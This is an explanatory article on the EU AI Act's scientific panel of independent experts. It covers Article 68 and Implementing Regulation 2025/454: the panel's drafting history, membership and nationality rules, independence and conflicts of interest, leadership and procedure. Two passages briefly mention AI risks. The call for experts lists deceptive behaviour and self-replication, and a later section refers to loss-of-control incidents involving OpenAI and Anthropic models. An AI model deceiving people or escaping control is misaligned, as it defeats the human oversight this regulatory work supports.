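# The EU AI Act's Scientific Panel of Independent Experts: Article 68 and Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454

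## What does Article 68 require, and how did it enter the AI Act?

The scientific panel of independent experts advises the European Commission and national authorities on enforcing the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its work concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Panel members can warn the Commission that a model may be dangerous, help it test models, and advise it on which models belong under the Act's strictest rules. They also help national regulators on request. They cannot fine a company or take a product off the market, because the Act reserves those powers for the Commission and the national authorities. The Commission appointed the first panel on 1 June 2026, with 60 experts, the most the rules allow.

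*Article 68* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to make rules for setting up the scientific panel and lists the panel's tasks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (the Implementing Regulation) creates the panel and supplies the details that Article 68 leaves out.

### The AI Act and its institutions

The AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. National market surveillance authorities check most of these. A separate chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. The Act places its duties on the provider, the person or body that develops a model (or has one developed) and puts it on the market under its own name.

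Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have the heaviest duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because this is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations on numbers. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding this threshold, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below it. Both cases require a judgment about what the model can do, and a panel of scientists can help with that judgment.

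The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission. Under the Act's definitions, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. So when the panel advises the AI Office under Article 68, it is advising the institution that picks its members.

The panel works alongside two other bodies, the European Artificial Intelligence Board and the advisory forum. The Board has one representative per member state and coordinates national enforcement. The forum brings together stakeholders from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. Academics can serve on both the forum and the panel, but they represent a stakeholder group in the forum and serve in a personal capacity on the panel.

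### The text of Article 68, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires the Commission to make provisions for the panel, which is meant to support enforcement of the Act. The Commission must do this through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of an EU law under a power granted by that law. It must adopt the measure by the examination procedure, which gives member states a vote. The paragraph sets no deadline.

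Paragraph 2 deals with the members. The Commission selects them for "up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in the field of AI", and it has to be the expertise that the panel's tasks require. Three conditions follow:

- particular expertise and competence in AI;
- independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models;
- an ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

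The drafting is a little loose. Article 68 requires "the scientific panel" to be able to demonstrate these conditions, which could suggest a test for the group as a whole. The Implementing Regulation resolves this for independence, the most important condition, by requiring each expert to be independent. Article 68 does not define independence or specify whether a past job, a research grant or a shareholding would count against a candidate.

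The same paragraph requires the Commission to set the size of the panel according to "the required needs". The Commission must consult the Board on the number but does not need its consent. It must also ensure fair gender and geographical representation, though Article 68 sets no quotas. The Implementing Regulation added the ceiling of 60 members and the nationality quotas.

Paragraph 3 lists the tasks. Its opening words direct the panel to "advise and support" the AI Office, "in particular" on the matters that follow, so the list is open to additions. Point (a) is the longest and covers general-purpose models and the systems built on them. It has five parts:

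- alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks at EU level, under the procedure in Article 90;
- contributing to tools and methods for evaluating what models and systems can do, including benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks);
- advising on the classification of models with systemic risk;
- advising on the classification of "various" general-purpose models and systems;
- contributing to tools and templates.

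Of these, only the alert can start a formal procedure. The other four are ordinary expert advice, though the advice on classification could be influential in practice because classification determines which providers have the heavier duties. The fourth part overlaps with the third, and the Act does not explain what the fourth adds. One reading is that it covers borderline cases, such as whether a model is general enough to count as general-purpose.

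The remaining points of paragraph 3 concern enforcement in the member states. Under point (b), the panel supports market surveillance authorities when they request it. Under point (c), it supports cross-border work, such as a joint investigation by several countries into an AI system that presents a serious risk in more than one of them. National authorities keep their powers in such cases. Point (d) concerns the Union safeguard procedure. If one country restricts an AI system and another objects, the Commission must decide whether the restriction was justified, and the panel may help the AI Office reach that decision.

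Paragraph 4 requires experts to be impartial and objective and to keep confidential whatever they learn in their work. They may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone". This wording makes no exception for the Commission, so it may assign a task to an expert but may not dictate the answer. Each expert must draw up a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have systems to manage and prevent conflicts of interest.

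Paragraph 5 requires the implementing act to set the conditions and procedures under which the panel and its members issue alerts and request the AI Office's assistance. Article 69, on national authorities' access to the experts, originally required the act to cover the fees that member states might have to pay as well.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, thus fixed the panel's purpose, its core tasks, the independence of its members and the public disclosure of their interests. The Commission cannot change any of this by an implementing act. It could, however, decide much of what makes an advisory body strong or weak, including how long members serve, who chairs the panel, whether members are paid, and how many must agree before the panel can issue an alert. Article 68 would have allowed the Commission to require unanimity for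 an alert, or the agreement of only a handful of members.

Recital 151, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives the legislator's reasons for the panel. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 151 links the panel mainly to the AI Office's monitoring of general-purpose models, and adds that member states should be able to request support from "the pool of experts constituting the scientific panel". The word "pool", which does not appear in Article 68, is left over from an earlier version of the idea.

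### From a pool of experts to a panel

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained no scientific panel. It also had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so there was little central enforcement for such a panel to support. It did provide for a Board of national supervisory authorities, which could invite outside experts to its meetings.

The Council rewrote the proposal over the next year and a half, under the Slovenian, French and Czech presidencies in turn. A 2022 working draft includes wording that would give experts a standing role by making eight independent experts members of the Board, two each for small companies and start-ups, large enterprises, academia and civil society (Council of the European Union, 2022). These experts would have been interest representatives as much as scientists. The Council later dropped the idea, and its later text gives each member state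 one seat on the Board and includes no seats for experts.

In July 2022, the Czech Presidency asked governments to choose between options on four unresolved issues, including governance and enforcement, according to a note of 23 September 2022 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). The Council's "general approach", which it took up for approval on 6 December 2022, included an Article 68b on a "central pool of independent experts" (Council of the European Union, 2022). The Commission was to set up this pool by an implementing act if the Board requested it. The experts would have supported market surveillance authorities at their request, supported cross-border investigations, and advised the Commission in the safeguard procedure.

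Those three tasks are now points (b), (c) and (d) of Article 68(3), almost unchanged. The pool served national regulators, some of whom could not expect to hire AI specialists. It had no special role concerning general-purpose models and no power to issue alerts.

In the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, Parliament instead wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body with its own legal personality. It also wanted the law itself to set obligations for "foundation models", the term then common for large general-purpose models. Outside advice would come mainly through an advisory forum. The forum entered the Act as a body separate from the panel, which helps explain why the Act has two advisory bodies that include academics.

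Negotiations on the pool then stalled. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a Presidency progress note dated 25 September 2023, lists the articles on which negotiators had reached provisional agreement. The list covers Articles 60 to 68e, except 63a and 68b. The Presidency gives no reason for omitting 68b, but it explains that some provisions had to wait for political decisions on governance and on foundation models. Article 68b, which dealt with who helps whom with enforcement, would fit that description.

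The decisive change came two months later, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 28 November 2023. By then the Presidency had merged the two institutions' approaches into a set of rules for general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models with systemic risk. It argued that such rules needed "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement". National authorities would continue to supervise AI systems, but the Commission would have exclusive powers over general-purpose models. It would entrust this work to an AI Office within the Commission, which would have "a strong link with the scientific community" through the scientific panel.

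An annex to the note contains a draft Article 58b that is nearly word for word today's Article 68. The Presidency kept the pool's three tasks as points (b) to (d) and added a new point (a) before them, covering alerts, evaluation methods and advice on classification. Elsewhere in the annex, it gave the panel a role in requests for information from providers and in evaluations of models, and these provisions became parts of Articles 91 and 92. Point (a) came from the late talks on foundation models, while points (b) to (d) came from the Council's pool for national authorities. The order matters when reading the Article because the original service to national regulators now comes second to supporting a central enforcer.

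Little changed in the panel's own article after that. The November draft required independence from providers of general-purpose "systems" as well as models, and the final text drops the word there, probably because the phrase "AI systems" already covers them. The rules for classifying models as posing systemic risk changed more. The draft presumed high-impact capabilities only above 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the final threshold. It also contained a presumption about market reach for models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The lower computing threshold brings more models into the systemic-risk class, so the AI Office might want advice on more questions.

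Negotiators reached a political deal on the Act in December 2023. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act is dated 13 June 2024.

### How the Commission adopted the Implementing Regulation

The choice of an implementing act affected how much control Parliament and the member states had over the panel's rules. Under EU law, the Commission can complete a statute in two main ways, by delegated act or by implementing act. Parliament or the Council of the European Union can veto a delegated act. For an implementing act, representatives of the member states vote on the draft in a committee, and Parliament can only object that the Commission has exceeded its powers. In its November 2023 note, the Council said it preferred implementing acts because they involve governments more closely. The note lists six provisions on which Parliament and the Council disagreed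 about the type of act. The panel provision is not among them, although "implementing act" was still in square brackets in draft Article 58b.

The examination procedure is the stricter of the two committee procedures for implementing acts. The Commission chairs the committee but has no vote. Member states decide by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of the countries (15 of 27) representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If the committee approves the draft, the Commission must adopt it. If the committee rejects the draft, the Commission may not adopt it, but can amend it or take it to an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually adopt the draft, except in some cases, such as when a simple majority of countries opposes it. A group of governments could therefore have blocked the rules on the panel, but Parliament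 had no power to do so.

The Commission published a draft and invited public comments from 18 October to 15 November 2024. It then submitted a text to the Artificial Intelligence Committee, which consists of national representatives and was set up under the AI Act. Recital 13 of the Implementing Regulation states that the measures are "in accordance with the opinion" of that committee, which is the standard wording for a favourable vote. The recital does not give the date of the vote or the count, so it does not show whether any government voted against or abstained.

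The European Commission adopted the Implementing Regulation on 7 March 2025 and published it in the Official Journal on 10 March. It entered into force on 30 March 2025, the twentieth day after publication.

Article 68 did not yet apply on that date. The AI Act had been in force since August 2024, but its governance chapter, which contains Article 68, applied only from 2 August 2025. The Commission used its power about five months before the Article applied, which left time to recruit. The appointments still came ten months after 2 August 2025. Article 68 sets no deadline, so the delay did not breach it, and the panel was in place two months before the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026.

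### The Digital Omnibus left Article 68 unchanged

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The second round of political talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission ended without agreement on 28 April 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note written two days later, lists five topics for the next round, and the scientific panel is not among them. The topics include a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent and the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities.

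The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) has been in force since 27 July 2026. It amends the AI Act in 43 points but does not change Article 68, so the article's 2024 text remains in force.

Some of the amendments affect the panel indirectly. One replaces the rule in Article 69 on what member states pay for the experts' help. Another requires adequate resources for the AI Office, subject to the EU's budget procedure. The new Article 75 may matter most to the panel. It widens the AI Office's exclusive supervision, which now covers many AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

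Article 68(3)(a) already covers general-purpose "models and systems", so the panel can advise on part of this larger field without a change to its mandate. It is less certain whether the AI Office will consult the panel, because a new Article 75a allows the Office to appoint "independent external experts and auditors" for this supervision and does not mention the panel.

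## Who may sit on the panel, and for how long?

The Commission recruits panel members through a public call for applications and appoints them for two years at a time. Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation sets the panel's size and selection criteria, Article 4 covers terms of office, and Article 10 requires members to be independent of AI companies. The independence rule, which the Commission rewrote between the October 2024 draft and the final text, remains the most contested of the three articles.

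### Size and nationality

The European Commission sets the number of members for each term, up to a maximum of 60, and announces it in the call. According to Recital 3, the maximum is meant to balance the panel's ability to function well with the need for diverse expertise, and the Commission will evaluate the figure in the light of experience.

In its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, the European policy arm of a professional society for computing, argued that the Commission should describe the panel's work in more detail before limiting the number of experts, since the number depends on how many sub-fields they have to cover. The Commission kept its ceiling, though recital 3 ties the number for each term to the expected workload.

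The nationality rules apply to the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Article 3(4) requires one to three members from each of these 30 countries, provided that the country has an applicant who meets the criteria and that the Commission can cover the relevant fields of expertise while meeting these limits. At least four-fifths of the panel must also be EEA nationals, so a panel of 60 must have at least 48 EEA nationals and at most 12 others.

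The second proviso loosens the maximum as well as the minimum. As Article 3(4) is worded, the Commission could appoint a fourth German if the panel would otherwise have nobody who can measure the computing power used in training. But Recital 4 says there should "in any event" be no more than three experts from each country. The article prevails over the recital, so the Commission probably has this power, but a fourth appointment would be open to dispute.

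The ACM committee had asked for roughly this flexibility, arguing that some high-demand expertise may exist only in certain regions. The marked-up draft in the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024) contains only the first proviso, so the Commission seems to have added the second after the consultation.

It did not need the extra room for the first panel. The European Commission's list of members, last updated on 5 November 2026, gives one nationality for each expert:

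| Members per country | Countries | Total members |
|---|---|---|
| EEA, three each | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| EEA, two each | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| EEA, one each | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 16 |
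| EEA, none | Liechtenstein | 0 |
| Outside the EEA, two each | Canada, United Kingdom, United States | 6 |
| Outside the EEA, one each | Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine | 5 |

That makes 49 EEA nationals, or 81.7 per cent, and 11 others. The panel has only one more EEA national than it needs, so it would fall below the minimum if people from outside the EEA replaced two of them.

Switzerland belongs to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) but not to the EEA, so its national counts among the 11. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) obscures this distinction by stating that 80 per cent of the experts must come from "the EU or EFTA Member States".

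Liechtenstein's absence from the panel is lawful if either proviso applies. The simplest explanation is that nobody suitable applied from a country of about 40,000 people, but the Commission gives no reason in its list. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act, states that the panel has at least one expert from every EEA country, but the Commission's list includes nobody from Liechtenstein.

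The Commission must ensure gender balance on the panel "to the extent possible", but there is no quota. When it chooses between two equally qualified candidates, it must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. How often this preference applies depends on how readily the Commission judges candidates to be equally qualified.

### Expertise and the 2025 call

The October 2024 draft required "scientific or technical expertise in the field of artificial intelligence", including knowledge of applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality where appropriate. The ACM committee thought the panel might also need experts in ethics, law, economics and the behavioural sciences. The final text moves in that direction by adding "sociotechnical" expertise, meaning knowledge of how a technology and the people and institutions around it affect each other. It also accepts expertise on AI's impacts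 or on anything else relevant to enforcing the Act. A labour economist or a discrimination lawyer fits this wording more easily than the draft's.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, was more worried about technical depth. It wanted Article 3 to name fields such as training methods, model evaluation, safety engineering and cybersecurity, and to require proportionate representation of each. It argued that a specific list would attract strong technical candidates and make sure the panel could assess the most advanced models.

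The Commission left the list out of the Implementing Regulation and put one in the call for applications instead, where it can change the list for each term without another vote by member states. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) names eight areas and required applicants to show expertise in at least one:

- evaluating what general-purpose models can do, tend to do and cause;
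- risk assessment methods;
- technical safeguards and risk management;
- misuse and deployment risks, from chemical and biological weapons to discrimination;
- the use of models for cyberattacks;
- providers' own security, including theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- emergent risks, such as deceptive behaviour, self-replication and recursive self-improvement;
- measuring the computing power used in training.

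Candidates needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, together with professional experience and "proven scientific impact" in research on AI or its effects. They sent a motivation letter of up to two pages, a CV and a declaration of interests. They did not have to be EU citizens. The call ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025, and the Commission appointed the panel eight and a half months later.

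All eight areas reflect the call's stated focus on general-purpose AI. This focus suits the AI Office better than the national authorities. A national authority investigating a faulty medical device, for example, might find many members who can test a language model but few who know about medical devices.

ACT | The App Association (2024), a trade group for small technology developers, wanted Article 3 to guarantee that the panel would include specialists who understand the constraints on small businesses. The Commission did not add this guarantee. It would have been awkward to combine with the independence rule, because staff of AI providers cannot join the panel, and a start-up that sells an AI system is a provider. Small companies got a place on the advisory forum instead, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

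Most of the 60 appointed experts work in academia, and the others work in bodies linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Ten of the 60 belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

### Terms, replacement and dismissal

Article 4 gives members a term of two years "with the possibility of renewals". The plural sets no limit on how often the Commission may reappoint someone. The Implementing Regulation limits only the Chair and Vice-Chair to one further term, although Global Relay's *EU appoints members to AI Act scientific and advisory groups* reported that this limit applies to members generally.

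Two years is short for an expert body. Core members of the European Medicines Agency's scientific advisory groups, for example, serve three. A short term lets the Commission bring in new expertise in a fast-changing field. It also means that every two years, members who want to stay need the approval of the institution they advise. The Implementing Regulation sets no criteria for renewal and does not specify whether sitting members must reapply, although Article 3 seems to provide for a new call for each term.

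Members have more protection during a term. The Commission may dismiss an expert who resigns, who no longer meets the independence rules or who breaches confidentiality. Treating a resignation as a dismissal brings it under the rule on replacements. Giving unwelcome advice is not a ground for dismissal. The 2025 call for applications adds another ground, for members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively". Article 4 has no such ground and a call cannot amend a regulation, so a member dismissed for that reason alone would have a fair argument against the dismissal.

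Replacements come from a reserve list of qualified applicants whom the Commission did not appoint, and they serve only for the rest of the term. FLI wanted a fresh call each time, because a reserve list leaves out people who were busy during the original call or have gained experience since. The draft provided only for the reserve list, but the final text also allows a new call "where necessary". In either case, the Commission must aim to preserve the panel's mix of expertise, geography and gender.

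### Independence from AI companies

Panel members can directly affect companies' interests. In autumn 2026, they contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A member employed by either company would have been helping to question their employer or its main competitor.

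The October 2024 draft had broad rules on conflicts of interest. It barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider and made "absence of conflict of interest" one of the selection criteria, as quoted in the *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation.

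The final text drops both phrases. Article 10(2) still requires experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, but explains this as being "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider" during their term, "which could affect" their independence, impartiality and objectivity. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, listed conflicts of interest among the areas where the act had changed significantly. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) notes that the new wording does not expressly rule out work for think tanks or copyright holders. The LexisNexis summary mentions only providers of general-purpose models, but the rule also covers providers of any AI system.

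The words "which could affect" are best read as limiting the rule to relationships that could actually influence the expert. If they only explained why employment and contracts are a problem, any contract with a provider would disqualify an expert, even a paid ChatGPT subscription. A university that releases its own AI system may also be a provider, and then every professor there would be disqualified as a provider's employee. The 2025 call leaves the words out and bars any contractual relationship with a provider, both during the term and at the time of application. Taken literally, it would have excluded nearly everyone qualified to apply.

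Past employment at an AI company does not disqualify an expert, and there is no cooling-off period after leaving. The Commission relies on disclosure for this and most other links. Experts must declare any interest that could compromise their independence or could reasonably be seen to do so, including relevant interests of close family members, and must update the declaration when circumstances change. The form covers jobs, consultancy, advisory boards and research funding from the past five years, as well as current investments that exceed €10,000 in one company or carry at least 5 per cent of the votes.

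Commission officials review each candidate's declared interests to decide whether they amount to a conflict. They may reject the candidate, appoint them with restrictions (such as staying out of certain discussions or votes) or find no conflict. The declarations of appointed members are public, but the Commission asks search engines not to list them.

### Should the Commission eliminate conflicts or manage them?

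ICCL had called for a strict rule before the draft appeared. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter sent to the Commission that September, argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It says the Commission therefore cannot "actively manage" conflicts, the phrase Article 68 uses. The letter quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL expected the Commission to find enough experts without conflicts, since public money already funds excellent academics, and suggested sending experts with conflicts to the advisory forum.

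Its legal argument relies on *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, a 2024 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. D & A Pharma had applied to sell a drug for alcohol dependence. After consulting a group of experts, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) advised against the drug, and the Commission refused to authorise it. One of the experts was leading a clinical trial of another company's drug for the same condition, and a second consulted for pharmaceutical companies. A lower court found no problem, partly because the group had reached its opinion collectively and nobody had shown that either expert was biased.

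The Court of Justice set that judgment aside. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people and companies a right to impartial treatment by EU bodies, and those bodies must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias. The company did not have to prove actual bias, which would have been impossible because the group deliberated in confidence. The fact that the group gave its opinion collectively did not repair the defect, since any member may sway a discussion.

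This reasoning applies fairly well to the panel. If the Commission imposed heavier duties on a provider after taking the panel's advice, the provider could look for one member with a conflict of interest and challenge the decision on that ground. The absence of conflicts among the other 59 members would be a weak defence.

The argument against a strict bar is that it would exclude people the panel needs. The Commission and EMA argued in the D & A Pharma case that impartiality must be weighed against the need for a high level of expertise. FLI's submission describes advanced expertise on AI risks as "generally scarce globally", though FLI was arguing for places for non-Europeans, not looser conflict rules. Much practical knowledge of how to test the largest models comes from working with the companies that build them, so a panel without such links might be independent but struggle to judge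 what a company tells it.

The Court partly accepted this, holding that the need for the best scientific advice can justify some relaxation of impartiality, as long as the safeguards are proportionate to the interest involved. But it said EMA could not let experts with serious conflicts take part on the "pretext" of maximising the number of experts available. The judgment therefore supports a firm rule against working on a file while being paid by a competitor of the company concerned, but not ICCL's claim that conflicts can never be managed.

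LexisNexis expected the ruling to cause difficulties for EMA. Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024) reported that within days EMA annulled a neurology group's advice on the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi, which delayed the drug's approval. A similar problem with an alert about a dangerous AI model could delay urgent action by weeks. This is a good reason to screen members strictly for conflicts of interest at the start, whatever one thinks of ICCL's wider argument.

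### Grants, shares and evaluation contracts

If a provider gives a research grant to a panel member's university, the contract is between the company and the university. The member is not a party to it, so Article 10(2) does not clearly apply, even if the grant pays for the member's whole laboratory. The member must still declare the grant, because the form covers support for "the research entity to which you belong". If the member signs the grant agreement personally, they do have a contract, and it then matters whether that contract could affect their independence, as one that pays their salary surely could.

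The final text is weakest on shareholdings. The draft's ban on financial interests would have covered a large shareholding, but the specific test in Article 10(2) does not. A shareholder is not an employee, and someone who buys shares on a stock exchange usually has no contract with the company that would fall under the rule. The Commission could still refuse a candidate with a large shareholding under the AI Act's general requirement of independence, but it would have no specific threshold to apply. The €10,000 figure only determines which investments the form's question covers.

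The easiest case is an expert who signs a contract with a provider to test its models, because that contract could plainly affect the expert's advice about them. If the provider instead hires a testing organisation that employs the panel member, Article 10(2) again does not clearly apply, although the member's income may depend on the provider's business. EMA's policy on competing interests avoids this gap by defining consultancy as giving advice to a company "regardless of contractual arrangements or any form of remuneration". The AI Office also looks beyond contracts when it considers the outside evaluators that providers use, who should be free of the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence", according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Panel members may have to judge these evaluators'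 work, so it would be strange to hold the members to a lower standard.

A separate rule applies when the Commission hires a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission must check whether the evaluation could affect a panel task the member already has and, if so, give that task to someone else.

*Managing experts' conflicts of interest in the EU joint clinical assessment* (Gentilini and Parvanonva, 2024) describes more precise rules in the Commission's 2024 regulation on assessing health technologies, which includes a matrix showing which interests should disqualify an expert. The Implementing Regulation has no such matrix for the AI panel, so officials decide case by case. They must publish members' declarations but not their own conclusions about them. A reader can therefore find out that a member has declared a grant or a shareholding, but not necessarily whether the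 Commission kept that member away from any of the panel's work.

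## Who runs the panel and sets its procedure?

Panel members propose their own leaders, and the Commission appoints them. The Commission also assigns most of the panel's tasks, supplies its staff and must agree to its rules of procedure, but members may start work on their own initiative. Articles 5 to 9 of the Implementing Regulation set out these powers, and Articles 11 to 13 cover the experts' duties of commitment and confidentiality and the rules on publication.

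### Chair and Vice-Chair

At the start of each two-year term, the members recommend a Chair and a Vice-Chair from among themselves, and the Commission appoints them. A recommendation needs a simple majority of all members, so on a panel of 60 it takes 31 votes. The Chair and Vice-Chair may serve one further term. If either leaves early, the panel and the Commission repeat the procedure, and the successor serves the rest of the term.

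Article 5 leaves the appointment with the Commission, although LexisNexis reported that the members' choice no longer needs the Commission's endorsement. Article 5 does not specify whether the Commission may reject the people the members recommend. The Commission probably cannot appoint someone they have not recommended, since that would make the recommendation pointless.

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as Chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as Vice-Chair. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions only the nomination. The Commission has probably appointed them by now, since *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) calls them Chair and Vice-Chair in its account of the advisory forum's meeting on 16 November.

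The forum elected its two co-Chairs at that meeting. Under rules from 2009, the scientific panels of EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, also elected their own Chairs, normally by secret ballot. The Commission could have let the AI panel's members elect their Chair too.

The Chair has modest powers and cannot assign tasks. The Commission must consult the Chair before assigning work, experts must answer the Chair's requests, and the Chair may ask for a hearing with outside stakeholders. The Implementing Regulation gives the Vice-Chair no specific duties.

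### The secretariat

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide the secretariat. It looks for conflicts of interest, checks that members follow the rules of procedure and do the tasks requested of them, and processes requests from national authorities. The panel also needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure, so artificialintelligenceact.eu understates the secretariat's role by describing it as "administrative support".

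The European Commission's 2025 call for applications describes the secretariat as processing the panel's requests for additional expertise, but under Article 6 the secretariat processes requests from market surveillance authorities to the panel. Article 6 prevails, so the panel has no express right to bring in an outside specialist when its members lack the necessary knowledge, though it can hear from one at a hearing.

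### Who assigns the work?

After consulting the Chair, the Commission chooses the members who will work on each task. It may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It must consider their expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and any security concerns. Members may volunteer, and the Commission must consult them before appointing them. If a member can no longer do the work, the Commission appoints a replacement.

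Three people may therefore do most of the detailed work on a question put to a panel of 60, so it matters who they are. A specialist in cyberattacks and a specialist in discrimination could write very different first drafts about the same model. The Commission makes this choice for the AI panel, but under *Chapter III Operation of the Panel*, part of the rules for an EU panel that judges whether tobacco products have a characterising flavour, the Chair may appoint the rapporteur.

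The Implementing Regulation is inconsistent about who makes these appointments. Article 7 names the Commission, as does Article 14, which covers help for national authorities. Recital 6 names the Chair and the secretariat, while Articles 15 and 19 name the secretariat.

Article 7(2) of the October 2024 draft let "the Secretariat, in consultation with the Chair" appoint a rapporteur "and one or more contributors", as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), the web version of its submission. ICCL's submission shows that recital 6 of the draft already referred to the Chair and the secretariat. The Commission most likely rewrote Article 7 after the consultation and forgot to change the other provisions. This is an inference from the wording, since the recitals give no reason for the change. It is consistent with Bertuzzi's report, on the day of publication,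 that the panel's internal procedures had changed significantly. The 2025 call still uses the draft's wording, three months after the Commission adopted the final text.

Another slip is in Article 12, which refers to hearings under Article 7(4), although the rule on hearings is in Article 7(5). The mistake may predate the final text, because FLI's comments on the draft already cited the rule as Article 7(5).

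The inconsistency should make little practical difference, because the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre are both part of the Commission. However, under Article 15, only a rapporteur "appointed by the Secretariat" may ask the AI Office to obtain information from a provider. A provider could resist such a request by arguing that a rapporteur appointed by the Commission does not qualify. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would prevent every rapporteur appointed under Article 7 from making a request.

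### The rules of procedure

The secretariat proposes the rules of procedure, and the members adopt them by a simple majority of the whole panel, with the secretariat's agreement. Members can therefore reject the secretariat's draft but cannot impose their own, and the Implementing Regulation has no procedure for resolving a deadlock. The panel must review the rules at least every two years, also in agreement with the secretariat.

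The rules must include:

- procedures for carrying out the panel's tasks under Article 68(3) of the AI Act;
- rules for applying the principles in Articles 10 to 13 on independence, commitment, transparency and confidentiality;
- voting rules, including rules for a silence procedure.

In a silence procedure, members receive a written proposal, which passes unless they object by a deadline. Using this procedure could matter a great deal on this panel. Because a simple majority means a majority of all members, not replying has the same effect as voting no in an ordinary vote, whereas it helps the proposal pass in a silence procedure. The rules of procedure will have to specify which decisions the panel may take this way, how long members have to reply and how many objections block a proposal.

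No rules of procedure for the panel were public on 6 December 2026, so its quorum, notice periods and detailed voting rules are unknown. The Implementing Regulation does not set a quorum. The panel may not have adopted any rules yet. The European Commission's account of the panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November 2026, does not mention them, whereas the advisory forum adopted its own rules a week earlier, according to Uuk. The secretariat must publish the panel's rules "without undue delay" once they are adopted.

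Article 11 requires experts to complete their tasks within the timelines set in the rules of procedure. Until those rules exist, experts have no timelines to meet under that article.

In its call, the European Commission makes English the usual language for meetings and working documents, and expects members to attend "systematically", prepare for meetings and comment on drafts. The panel first met in person in Brussels in November, and members could also join online.

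### Own-initiative work and pay

Article 7(2) lets members decide "at any time" to prepare qualified alerts or carry out other panel tasks on their own initiative. This is the panel's main protection if the AI Office would rather not ask about something. Neither the draft wording that the Future of Life Institute reproduces nor the 2025 call contains this sentence, so the Commission probably added it after the consultation.

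The right belongs to "members", with no minimum number, so one expert could begin drafting an alert alone. The panel can issue the alert only by majority vote.

Under Article 9, the Commission pays experts only if it has appointed them as rapporteur or contributor and the AI Office has requested the task. An expert therefore earns nothing for working on an alert that the AI Office did not request. Members who only attend meetings and comment on drafts also receive no fee, but the Commission reimburses their travel and, where the secretariat considers it appropriate, their subsistence costs, within the limits of its annual budget. The Implementing Regulation sets no rates and refers to the Commission's general rules on paying experts.

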